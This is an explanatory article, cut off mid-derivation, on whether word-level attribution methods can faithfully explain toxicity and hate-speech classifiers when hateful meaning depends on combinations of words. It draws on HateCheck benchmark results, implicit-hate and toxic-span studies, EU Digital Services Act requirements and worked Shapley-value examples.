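# Can toxicity and hate-speech classifiers be explained faithfully when meaning depends on combinations of words?

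## What a toxicity classifier does and what an explanation of it claims

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores a text for toxicity, hate or abuse. A threshold turns the score into a label, which platforms use to remove a post, hide it or send it to a human moderator. Hate-speech classifiers are toxicity classifiers trained to detect attacks on social groups. Nobody can tell from a model's millions of parameters why one post got a high score, so researchers have developed methods to explain single decisions. Most give each word a number or highlight a few words.

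Hateful meaning, however, often depends on a combination of words. In the sentence "I hate [IDENTITY]", [IDENTITY] stands for an identity term, a word that names a social group, such as "women" or "Muslims". People say "I hate" about traffic, and they name social groups without hostility. Only the combination makes the sentence hateful, and a list that gives each word one number has no obvious way to show that. What the sentence means, what annotators (the people who label examples for training) marked in it, and what the classifier computed are separate things. An explanation of a classifier describes what it computed, so the explanation can be wrong even if it agrees perfectly with the sentence's meaning and with the annotators.

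In 2026 platforms use two broad kinds of classifier, often side by side. One is a fairly small model that developers train on labelled examples for this task alone. The Ukrainian news report *Нові моделі прийняття рішень ШІ можуть змінити модерацію контенту* (Sizov, 2026) reports that such models still do the moderation on most social platforms. The other is a large language model, a general text model that can apply a policy written in ordinary prose. X's *TERREG Report 2025* describes a hybrid of machine learning models, heuristics and large language models. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes a system at the delivery company DoorDash in which fast internal models filter the obvious cases and a language model scores the difficult ones.

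Meta is shifting more of the work to language models. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move to "more advanced AI systems", which Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identifies as tools built on large language models. These models have already taken over half of Meta's human review requests, according to a Financial Times story summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The two kinds are also becoming harder to distinguish. Sizov describes a small model from the company Musubi that applies a written policy in under 50 milliseconds and returns only a yes or no.

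Research on explanations has moved more slowly. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still used small trained models so that its results could be compared with earlier work. Most of the evidence on token-level explanations concerns such models.

### From text to label

Dhara and Sheth (2026) built a typical small classifier in *Beyond Accuracy*. Given "I hate [IDENTITY]", its tokenizer would first cut the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model takes as input. The three words here would probably give three tokens. A rare or deliberately misspelled word gives several, so anyone who wants a score for the whole word has to put the pieces back together. The tokenizer also adds a special classification token, which doesn't stand for any word.

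Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and the encoder transforms these vectors. Dhara and Sheth used RoBERTa-base, an encoder that its developers had already trained on a large body of general text. In each of its twelve layers it recomputes every token's vector from the vectors of all the tokens in the text. After a few layers the vector for "hate" depends on [IDENTITY] and the vector for [IDENTITY] depends on "hate". The vector of the classification token, *h*, depends on the whole sentence, and a final linear step turns it into a score:

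*z* = *w* · *h* + *b*,  *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Training fixes the numbers *w* and *b*, and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the label "toxic". If *p* is 0.93 for the running sentence and the threshold is 0.5, the sentence is labeled "toxic". A platform that wants fewer wrongful removals can set the threshold higher. The last step is a weighted sum of the entries of *h*, in which the encoder has already mixed the words together, so the model contains no separate quantity for "the contribution of the word *hate*" that one could look up.

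The training labels also depend on a threshold. The training data came from Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments from about 50 news websites, where each comment has a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Dhara and Sheth counted a comment as toxic if its score was at least 0.5. Comments scored 0.49 and 0.51 therefore got opposite labels, although human annotators had rated them almost the same.

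After training on 20,000 comments, the classifier labeled 94% of 4,000 new ones correctly. Only 316 of the 4,000 were toxic, so a model that never flagged anything would have reached 92% accuracy. The classifier found 196 of the toxic comments and missed 120. It also flagged 118 comments that the dataset labels as not toxic, so more than a third of its flags were wrong. The people who wrote those 118 comments would have had good reason to ask for an explanation.

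### Toxic, offensive, hateful

Whether a flag is wrong depends on the category, and datasets define the categories differently. "Toxic" is usually the widest category and concerns a comment's effect on a conversation, whoever the target is. The best-known scorer of this kind is the Perspective API, a free service from Google's unit Jigsaw. The directory entry *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)* describes its output as the impact people might perceive a comment to have on a conversation, with separate attributes for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. Jigsaw will end the service on December 31, 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool.

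"Hateful" is narrower and normally means an attack on people as members of a group. *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts that annotators labelled "hate", "offensive" or "normal". It has a separate "offensive" class because many messages contain offensive words without being hate speech, such as rap lyrics or messages in which members of a group use among themselves a [SLUR] that once targeted them. Annotators named target groups for offensive posts too, so the presence of a target is not enough to make a post hate speech. For 919 posts, the three annotators each chose a different class.

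The same label can also mean different things in different datasets. When Mathew and colleagues test for bias, they merge "hate" and "offensive" into a single class, "toxic". Muscato and colleagues use a Portuguese dataset whose only classes are "offensive" and "not offensive", so "offensive" there covers both of the classes that HateXplain separates. This matters for explanations because a classifier always chooses a label from a set of alternatives. Pointing to hostile wording may be enough to explain why a classifier labelled "I hate [IDENTITY]" as "toxic". If the label is "hateful", the explanation also has to show why the classifier did not choose "offensive", which requires both the hostile word and its target.

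### Explanations that work token by token

Explanations come in two formats. An attribution gives each token one number for its contribution to the classifier's score. A rationale is a set of tokens, without numbers, that a person or a method marks as the reason for the label.

The model's own attention weights are the source of numbers that takes the least computation. In each layer, the encoder computes a token's new vector partly as a weighted mix of all the tokens' vectors, and the attention weights are the weights in that mix. Muscato and colleagues take the weights that the classification token gives to every token in the text and treat them as the model's rationale. BERT-base, the encoder they use for English, has twelve layers with twelve sets of weights each, so anyone using this method must choose among 144 sets or average them. A large weight also doesn't show whether a token pushed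 the score up or down.

LIME does not need access to the model's internals. It makes many copies of the text with different words removed, such as "I hate" or "hate [IDENTITY]", and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a surrogate model, a simpler function that approximates the classifier's scores on these copies. The surrogate is usually a weighted sum with one weight per word, and those weights are the explanation.

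Integrated gradients starts from a baseline, an input without content, and moves in small steps from the baseline's vectors to those of the real text. At each step, it measures how strongly the score responds to a tiny change in each token's vector. To get a token's attribution, it averages these responses along the path and multiplies the average by how far the token's vector has moved.

Shapley-based scores use a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The tokens are the players and the classifier's score is the payoff. To score "hate", the method adds the tokens to an empty text one at a time, measures how much the classifier's score changes when "hate" is added, and averages that change over all possible orders. If the classifier reacts mainly to the pair of "hate" and [IDENTITY], the change is small when "hate" is added before [IDENTITY]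 and large when it is added after, so the Shapley score for "hate" lies in between.

A rationale can come from people or from a model. The HateXplain annotators highlighted the words they thought justified a label of hate or offence. Muscato and colleagues stress that annotators who agree on a label may highlight different words. To get a rationale from a model, researchers usually compute an attribution and keep the highest-scoring tokens.

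These methods can give different explanations of the same classifier. When Dhara and Sheth applied Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients to their RoBERTa model, the Shapley scores were concentrated on a few explicit words, such as insults, while the integrated-gradients values were spread over many tokens. For one comment that the model rated non-toxic with a probability of 0.997, the tokens with the largest integrated-gradients values included "away", "war", "to" and "http". Dhara and Sheth take this spread as a sign that integrated gradients picks up context, but it might also be noise. They compared selected examples by eye and did not measure which method came closer to what the model had computed, so their study doesn't show which explanation to believe.

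### Plausible and faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of an explanation that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which researchers measure in practice by how well it matches the reasons people would give. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes what made the classifier produce its output.

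An explanation can seem right to a person without being faithful to the classifier. Suppose a classifier's training data contained [IDENTITY] almost only in abusive comments, so it learned to give a high score to any text with that word in it. It scores "I hate [IDENTITY]" at 0.93, "I love [IDENTITY]" at 0.90, and "I hate Mondays" at 0.05. If an explanation of the first score highlighted "hate", moderators would find it convincing, but that word had almost nothing to do with the score. A faithful explanation would highlight only [IDENTITY], though it would look odd, perhaps even offensive. This example is invented, but Mathew and colleagues cite earlier findings that models may call comments toxic merely because they mention a group that people often attack.

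Jacovi and Goldberg regard an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would not show how the model worked. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore accept neither human approval nor better user performance as evidence of faithfulness. They also exclude human-provided labels from the test, because a method must be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

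Mathew and colleagues found something similar when they used LIME to identify the words behind several models' decisions on one antisemitic post. The models that correctly labelled it "hate" relied on different sets of words. A BERT model relied on several of the words that the annotators had marked but labelled the post "offensive". This is only one post, and LIME may have misidentified the words, but it illustrates that relying on the annotators' words is separate from reaching their verdict.

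Heat maps, which colour tokens by their scores, also have a limit that doesn't depend on the method used to produce them. Jacovi and Goldberg identify an assumption behind all heat maps, that the parts of a text contribute to the output independently of one another. They do not endorse the assumption, and they conclude only that heat maps can be faithful "under certain circumstances". Interactions break this assumption. An interaction is the part of a classifier's score that comes from tokens being present together and is not accounted for by the sum of their separate effects. If "hate" and [IDENTITY] each raise the score a little on their own but raise it a lot together, the surplus is the interaction.

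As classifiers improve, the usual explanations of them may get worse. The bad classifier in the invented case reacts to a single word, so a heat map could describe it quite accurately. A heat map is less suited to a better classifier that has learned that the hostility and its target belong together.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than demanding perfect faithfulness. An explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and a critic will always find an input on which it fails. For toxicity classifiers, texts whose label depends on a combination of words are an obvious kind of input to examine separately.

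### Who needs the reasons, and what the law requires

How faithful an explanation must be depends on who needs it. Users who appeal a moderation decision need to know what they are contesting, and review often changes the outcome. According to the European Commission's figures in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026), platforms' internal systems received 165 million appeals over two years, and 30% ended in a reversal. eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that independent dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. These rates cover all kinds of moderation decisions, and only those that someone challenged, so they are not error rates for toxicity classifiers.

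Moderators, by contrast, use explanations to find the relevant words quickly. A highlight can save them time even if it reveals little about the model, so plausibility may be most of what they want. But they may trust a flag because the highlighted word looks right. Faithfulness matters most to an auditor who checks a classifier for bias. The auditor needs to know whether an identity term raises the score by itself, and an explanation that always pointed to "hate" would hide that effect.

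Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, in the final text from the Council of the EU, requires hosting services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote content, cut off payments, or suspend a service or an account. Exceptions include deceptive high-volume commercial content, which is roughly spam. The statement must name the restriction, give the facts and circumstances behind the decision, cite the law or contract term the provider relies on, explain why the content violates it, and tell the user how to seek redress. Where applicable, it must also include information on the use of automated means, including whether they detected the content.

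None of this amounts to a faithful account of a model. The provider must explain why the post breaks the rule, for example why "I hate [IDENTITY]" violates a ban on attacking people for their religion. It must also disclose whether and where it used automation, but the article doesn't mention scores, words or the workings of a classifier. One could argue that the article requires more, since the statement must be as precise and specific "as reasonably possible" and a classifier's score is arguably one of the circumstances behind a decision. But the article ties precision in particular to the user's ability to seek redress, and a good account of the rule is often enough for that. A platform could therefore send a correct and lawful statement about the running sentence even if its classifier's score depended only on [IDENTITY].

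Platforms are changing how they explain moderation decisions to users. In March 2026 Meta introduced an AI support assistant that, as RTÉ reported, will let users see why Meta took their content down. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, is researching how companies can use language models for moderation while respecting human rights (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

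For appeals, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms other than micro and small enterprises to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and bars them from deciding solely by automated means. The staff compare the post with the rule, so they can quickly restore a comment such as "I love [IDENTITY]" without anyone finding out why the classifier flagged it.

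## How toxic meaning arises from combinations of words

In "I hate [IDENTITY]", the combination of "hate" and the identity term makes the sentence hateful. Other sentences are hateful only because of how three or four parts combine, and some depend on a fact that the post doesn't state. An explanation that scores or highlights words can only identify words in the post, so how much it can explain depends on which kind of sentence the classifier was given.

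### HateCheck and its paired sentences

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English texts, to test which kinds of sentences a classifier gets wrong. They count a text as hate speech if it abuses a protected group, or abuses people for belonging to one, where protected groups are defined by characteristics such as race, religion, sex and disability. After reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, they chose 29 "functional tests", each a set of texts with one feature in common, such as negation, and one correct label. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts and eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them. Most texts come from templates like "I hate [IDENTITY]", filled in for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

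Each harmless text is a hateful one with as little changed as possible, so "I love immigrants" is the counterpart of "I hate immigrants". A classifier that flags every text containing "immigrants" correctly flags the hateful sentence but also flags the friendly one. The same classifier could look good on ordinary test data, where the word may appear mostly in abusive posts.

Röttger and colleagues kept only the HateCheck texts for which at least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label, which was 99.4% of those they first wrote. Agreement was this high partly because they left out humour, since people disagree about when a joke is hateful, and texts whose meaning depends on a conversation or a picture. The texts average about nine words, so HateCheck hardly tests how classifiers handle words that are far apart.

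### Combinations within a single text

The simplest combination is a target and a derogation. In "[IDENTITY] are scum" the two are almost adjacent. In "I have met many [IDENTITY] and I hate every single one of them", the reader must infer that "them" refers to [IDENTITY]. The two can also be in separate sentences, with the insult first: "Of course they are stupid. They are just [IDENTITY] after all." In a long comment they could be several paragraphs apart, though all the information would still be in the text.

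Changing the target of a hostile phrase can turn hate speech into something else. "I really can't stand cauliflower" abuses nobody. "You make me sick" abuses a person, but not as a member of a group, and "Artists are parasites to our society" attacks a profession. The reader again has to combine the hostile phrase with its target, which is usually nearby. But whether the target counts as a protected group depends on a definition outside the text. The classification also depends on which label is being applied, since "You make me sick" is toxic but not hateful.

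Negation adds a third part. It cancels a threat in "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die", which is harmless, but turns a statement of respect into contempt in "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter", which is hateful. Because a "no" or "not" can make a sentence either more or less hateful, it has to be read together with the target and whatever it negates. The three parts normally share a clause, though many words can come between them.

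Counter-speech, a response that opposes hate speech, often quotes what it opposes. For example, "Statements like '[IDENTITY] are scum' are deeply hurtful" contains a complete hateful sentence, but the words around the quotation condemn it and make the whole harmless. In a longer post, the condemnation may come several sentences later, so a reader may need the entire text. Several people whom Röttger and colleagues interviewed worried that moderation systems flag counter-speech.

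Slurs are harder because the text may not contain enough information. "You are just a [SLUR] to me" is hateful. "I'm the freshest [SLUR] in the room" is an example of a reclaimed slur, one that members of the targeted group use among themselves. The "I'm" and the boast suggest this reading, but it depends on who is speaking, which often only the author's profile or the audience reveals. Homonyms are easier. One English slur is also an old word for "strange", and the harmless sense is clear when "feeling" comes right after it. Combinations with slurs also vary between languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, keeps the tests for counter-speech but omits those for reclaimed slurs and homonyms because most of these languages have no direct equivalents.

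### How classifiers handled them in 2020 and in 2026

Röttger and colleagues tested four classifiers in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were BERT models that they trained, one on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000. The other two were commercial products, the Perspective API's "identity attack" score and Two Hat's SiftNinja. SiftNinja recognised only 9% of the hateful texts, so its high accuracy on harmless texts means little. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the other three classifiers on eleven of the tests, with one example from each test.

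| Example from the test | Correct label | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate [IDENTITY]" | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 |
| "I love [IDENTITY]" | not hateful | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| "I live with two [IDENTITY]" | not hateful | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| "[IDENTITY] lives do not matter" | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 |
| "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" | not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
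| "Statements like '[IDENTITY] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| "You are just a [SLUR] to me" | hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| "I'm the freshest [SLUR] in the room" | not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| "I really can't stand cauliflower" | not hateful | 87.7 | 84.6 | 95.4 |
| "You make me sick" | not hateful | 27.7 | 55.4 | 84.6 |
| "[IDENTITY] belong in a zoo" | hateful | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 |

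Perspective was the best of the four overall but the worst on negated hate, where it classified 5 of 133 texts correctly. It was very good at recognising hateful phrases, but putting "no" in front of them almost never changed its classification. It failed on counter-speech in the same way. All three classifiers in the table would have scored far higher on a test containing only the hateful half of each pair.

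Language models made many of the same mistakes until recently. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck errors for Llama-3, Mistral and Flan-T5, averaged over several definitions of hate speech given to the models. All three did worst on quoted counter-speech, with error rates between 77% and 94%. Llama-3 had improved on negation, with an error rate of 37%, but it still misjudged 71% of the reclaimed slurs.

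By late 2026, newer models avoided most of these errors. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four commercial language models from Chinese developers on all of HateCheck. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on hateful texts and on harmless ones, was between 0.953 and 0.966. Balanced accuracy calculated from Röttger and colleagues' figures is 0.69 for Perspective and about 0.56 for the two BERT models. HateCheck's texts have been public for years, so the newer models may have been trained on them. Memorization could therefore explain some of the gain, but the gain is too large and too general for memorization to explain all of it.

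Among the remaining errors, MiniMax M3.1 Flash flagged 27 of the 173 texts that quote hate speech in order to condemn it. Its stated reasons mentioned the quotation but still cited the derogatory words as grounds for flagging the text. GLM-5.3-Flash flagged 13 harmless texts about Black people, 8 of which contained reclaimed slurs. All four models were wrong on the same 26 texts, when about three would be expected by chance. Of these, 24 were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck labels "non-hateful". The prompt in this test didn't define hate speech, so the models applied a wider definition of their own. Wang and Song treat these errors as a disagreement about what counts as hate speech, which seems right because the models didn't misunderstand the sentences.

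### Hate without an offensive word

Most of the hateful texts in HateCheck contain at least one openly hostile expression, but implicit hate speech contains none. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected tweets from accounts of American hate groups, filtered out those with known offensive words, and asked annotators which of the rest were hateful. One of their examples is "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white." Each word is harmless, and so is the pair "best places" and "majority white" if the two merely occur in the same text. The claim of superiority also depends on "not a coincidence", which turns a correlation into an explanation. The claim is in the text, but it is spread across nearly the whole sentence.

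The way two clauses are joined can also make a sentence toxic. In "I like him and he's white", which ElSherief and colleagues quote from their data, the "and" suggests that he is likeable because he is white. Writers often convey a stereotype by mentioning a group when it isn't relevant. The headline "three Muslims convicted" may be accurate, and its hostility comes from the choice to name the religion. A reader who doesn't know the case can't tell whether the religion was relevant.

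ElSherief and colleagues trained a BERT model on these tweets, and it distinguished implicit hate from harmless tweets with 78% accuracy, compared with 64% for Perspective. They took 100 hateful tweets that their best model had missed and sorted them by cause. The most common cause was the framing of people or groups, as in the headline (25%), followed by links between clauses (19%), idioms (17%), irony and coded symbols (15% each), common-sense assumptions (11%) and metaphor (7%). Some tweets had more than one cause. Adding facts from two knowledge databases about the people and groups in a tweet didn't improve the model.

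ElSherief and colleagues conclude that BERT goes beyond matching keywords, because it did better than simpler models based on word statistics. But the best of those simpler models still reached 73%, even after the filter had removed the offensive words, so the remaining vocabulary was often enough to classify a tweet. Tweets from hate groups have typical topics, and a classifier can learn to recognize those topics without learning what a tweet implies. It then also flags harmless tweets on the same topics. ElSherief and colleagues found that many of the wrongly flagged tweets contained terms such as "Jew" and "Black", and that others merely discussed diversity.

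Current models still detect implicit hate less reliably than open hate, though the gap has narrowed. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) applies HateCheck's approach to Southeast Asian languages. In one set of its tests, OpenAI's o3 recognised 98% of the texts that openly dehumanise a group but 79% of those that implicitly derogate one. Google's Gemini recognised 100% and 93%, respectively.

### When the information is outside the text

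Some posts can't be understood from their text alone. In *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2026) sort comments into three kinds by what the reader needs beyond the text. For the first kind, the wording is enough. The second alludes to an event or a group, and the reader has to know the reference. Their example is "The Atlantic is actually a big cup of bubble tea", which alludes to enslaved people whom traders threw overboard. The third is ambiguous without its setting, such as "Look at how 'brave' she is for wearing that." The reader would have to see the picture or know the running joke to tell whether this is praise or mockery.

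An explanation that scores individual words reveals little about the bubble tea sentence. A model may have learned the history in training and recognise the allusion, but a heat map could only colour "Atlantic" and "bubble tea", because no token states the fact that connects them. Coded terms pose a similar problem. Antisemitic users put a name or pronoun in triple parentheses, and readers who don't know the code won't understand what the brackets around "they" mean.

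Wang and colleagues built a system that supplies some of the missing information. When a comment contains an allusion, a language model writes a short analysis, and a smaller classifier reads the comment and the analysis together. A faithful attribution for this classifier might give the highest scores to words in the analysis, which the user didn't write. When a comment lacks a setting, a language model infers a likely one from the comment alone. It doesn't retrieve the real conversation, so its inference can be wrong even when it is reasonable.

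The same words can also mean different things in different contexts. For example, the invented reply "They should all go back where they came from" is hostile under a news story about refugees but harmless under a complaint about a delivery of broken chairs. A classifier that reads only the reply must give it the same score both times, so at any threshold it misclassifies one of them. An explanation of the score can't mention the context, because the classifier had no access to it. Meaning can depend on the author too. ElSherief and colleagues cite the tweet "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans", which they read as an ironic attack on non-white employees because a hate group posted it. From another account, it might be a comment on labour law. HateCheck excludes such cases by design, so a high score on it is not evidence that a model can handle them.

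### Toxic comments in which nobody marked a toxic word

A 2021 competition produced a large body of evidence on which words annotators mark in toxic comments. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 5*, asked teams to build systems that find "toxic spans", the stretches of text that make a comment toxic. To get reference answers, they took comments from Civil Comments that most earlier raters had called toxic and asked new raters to highlight the responsible parts. Raters who thought a comment wasn't toxic, or that they would have to highlight all of it, ticked a box instead of highlighting anything. A character counted as toxic if the majority of raters had highlighted it.

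Some toxic comments ended up with no toxic span. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), one team's report, counts 485 such comments among the 7,939 in the training data, or 6%. *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions* (Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues, 2022) presents a dataset of about 11,000 comments from the same source, of which about 5,000, or 45%, had no toxic span. One of them reads "So tired of all these Portlanders moving to California and ruining the culture", followed by a question about when it will stop. A rater would have had trouble choosing which part to mark as toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues attribute the empty annotations partly to comments like this one, whose message is toxic as a whole, and partly to the majority rule, which discards words that only one of three raters highlighted.

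The 45% is not a reliable measure of how much toxicity lies in combinations of words, since the jump from 6% suggests that the figure depends heavily on the procedure. In a smaller check in the 2022 study, five raters reviewed 87 of the comments, all of which earlier raters had called toxic, and a majority found only 51 of them toxic. Many comments may therefore have no span because the new raters saw nothing wrong with them. Other comments without a span contain openly abusive words. One of the competition's own examples is "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove." *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) notes that HateXplain also contains toxic posts without spans and suggests disagreement among annotators as one possible reason.

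The competing systems did extremely badly on comments without spans. Most had learned to mark the most negative words, and they marked something even when the reference answer was empty, which gave them a score of zero for that comment. They did well on the data as a whole, but so did a simple list of words, which scored 65 out of 100 for overlap with the raters' highlights, compared with 71 for the winning system. The list did so well because most of the training spans were single words such as "stupid" and "idiot". Pavlopoulos and colleagues report that the rarer long spans depended more on context and were harder for systems to find.

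A correct span can still leave out words that the toxic meaning depends on. In "Youre an idiot", one of the competition's examples, the raters marked only "idiot". But "I felt like an idiot" isn't toxic, so the insult also depends on "youre". The raters presumably knew this, though they marked only the word that stood out, as the instructions encouraged them to do.

### When the classifier uses fewer words than the reader

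A classifier can rely on one word even when a text's meaning depends on a combination of words. The BERT model trained on 25,000 tweets flagged 89% of the texts like "I hate [IDENTITY]", but also 78% of those like "I love [IDENTITY]" and 79% of neutral ones like "I live with two [IDENTITY]". The first figure is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned to connect hostility with a target. In many of these sentences, the identity term was probably enough to trigger the flag. The model also flagged 72% of the texts like "You make me sick", which contain no identity term. HateCheck's definition of hate speech requires both abuse and a protected target, but the model often flagged texts that contained only abuse or only a mention of a protected group.

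The results on HateCheck's 81 reclaimed-slur texts, which contain five different slurs, show the pattern at the level of single words. The model flagged all 47 texts that contained one of three slurs, and none of the 15 that contained another. The sentences around the slurs varied but seem to have had no influence on the verdict. Dhara and Sheth saw something similar in their RoBERTa classifier, where the attribution for some wrongly flagged comments was concentrated on one swear word or political term. Their evidence is weaker because it assumes that the attribution was faithful, whereas the HateCheck results rely only on the model's verdicts.

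When a classifier flags "I hate [IDENTITY]" solely because of the identity term, a faithful explanation must report only that term, even though the sentence is hateful only when "hate" and the identity term are combined. We can't fault an explanation method for omitting an interaction until we have shown that the classifier computed one.

To establish this, one has to vary the sentence and observe how the classifier responds. The classifier's label for one sentence is not enough, and neither are averages over a whole test, because they mix templates and groups. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) varies HateCheck's texts in this way to measure each word's causal necessity and causal sufficiency.

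A classifier's verdict can also depend on a combination of words that makes no difference to the meaning. Wang and Song compared the verdicts of four models on 325 hateful templates in which only the identity term changed. Hy4 Preview's verdict depended on the group in 10.5% of the templates. It classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful, but the same sentence about women as personal dislike. It flagged most other hateful sentences about women, so the word "women" didn't prevent a hateful verdict by itself, but only in combination with certain phrases, such as "like you". Under HateCheck's definition the two sentences are equally hateful. An annotator might well highlight "can't stand" in both, but a faithful explanation of why Hy4 Preview classified one as personal dislike would have to include "women".

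## What one score per word can and cannot record

An attribution condenses a classifier's behaviour on a text into one number per word. The loss is easiest to see when the behaviour is fully known, so take two invented classifiers, A and B, and the sentence "I hate [IDENTITY]". Masking "hate", the identity term, both or neither, while "I" stays in place, gives four versions of the sentence. These are the scores:

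| Words left visible | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "hate" | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| [IDENTITY] | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Classifier A gives a high score only when the text contains both "hate" and the identity term. Classifier B adds 0.5 for "hate" and 0.4 for the identity term, whatever else the text contains. At a threshold of 0.35, both flag the full sentence, but only B flags a bare mention of the group. An auditor checking for bias would want to know about this difference first, but the usual attributions don't show it.

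### Two classifiers with the same explanation

Let *N* be the set of the *n* words in a text, and let *v*(*S*) be the classifier's score when only the words in *S* are visible. The Shapley value of word *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* of words that don't include *i*. The second bracket is the change in the score when word *i* joins the words in *S*. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*.

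Two words can be added in only two orders. In A, "hate" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The identity term adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, which averages to 0.4. In B, "hate" adds 0.5 and the identity term adds 0.4 in either order, so the explanations of A and B are identical.

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar pair of models, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ and *x*₁ + 2*x*₂*x*₃. For the input (1, 1, 1), both get Shapley values of 1, 1 and 1, although raising *x*₂ changes the second model's output more than raising *x*₁ does.

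Many different classifiers can get the same explanation. If the fully masked sentence scores 0 and the full one 0.9, Shapley values of 0.5 for "hate" and 0.4 for the identity term show only that "hate" alone scores 0.1 more than the identity term alone. A third classifier could score 0.9 for "hate" alone and 0.8 for the identity term alone, and it would get the same explanation, although either word is enough for a high score and adding the other raises it by at most 0.1. The ambiguity grows with the length of the text. A text of nine words, the average length in HateCheck, has 512 masked versions, and an attribution describes them with only nine numbers.

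### Where the interaction goes

The missing quantity is easy to calculate for a pair of words. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, write the interaction of words *i* and *j*, when a set *T* of other words is visible, as

*v*(*T* ∪ {*i*, *j*}) − *v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T* ∪ {*j*}) + *v*(*T*).

For A this is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6, and for B it is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0 = 0. In a longer text the result can change with *T*, so researchers average it over the possible sets. Similar indices exist for groups of three or more words.

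Shapley values do account for interactions, and Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that Shapley values divide each one equally among the words involved. In A, "hate" gets its own 0.2 plus half of the 0.6 interaction, and the identity term gets its own 0.1 plus the other half. A reader who sees only the totals, 0.5 and 0.4, can't recover the interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that individual Shapley values can't show whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions.

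Dividing the interaction is still better than ignoring it. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) gives the example of "not", which has no positive or negative sentiment by itself and would score near zero if a method looked at it alone. A Shapley value also includes its effect on other words. Suppose a good classifier scores "No [IDENTITY] deserves to die" at 0.1, the same sentence without "No" at 0.9, and any input with the words after "No" masked at 0. If those words are treated as a single unit, "No" gets −0.4 and the rest gets 0.5. In a classifier that disregards negation, as Perspective mostly did on HateCheck, "No" would get about 0. A moderator could use these scores to distinguish the two classifiers, but couldn't learn from them that "No" has no effect of its own in either.

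A word that never changes the classifier's score always gets a Shapley value of 0, but a word with a value of 0 may still affect the score. Kumar and colleagues invent an admissions rule that depends on an applicant's gender and department. For one applicant, both factors get a value of 0 because their interaction cancels their separate effects, so the explanation does not show the discrimination. An identity term could get a value of 0 in a toxicity classifier in the same way.

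Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a Shapley residual with each Shapley value. It measures how far a word's effect is from being the same in every context. The residuals are zero for both words in B and nonzero for both in A. A word's residual doesn't identify which other word it interacts with, though residuals for sets of words can help to find it. Calculating residuals exactly requires the classifier's score for every combination of visible words.

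### How a good fit can hide the difference

LIME's word scores are the weights of an additive fit, and one might expect a poor fit to give the interaction away. For A, the best additive fit to the four versions, with equal weight on each, is

−0.15 + 0.5 × ("hate" visible) + 0.4 × ([IDENTITY] visible).

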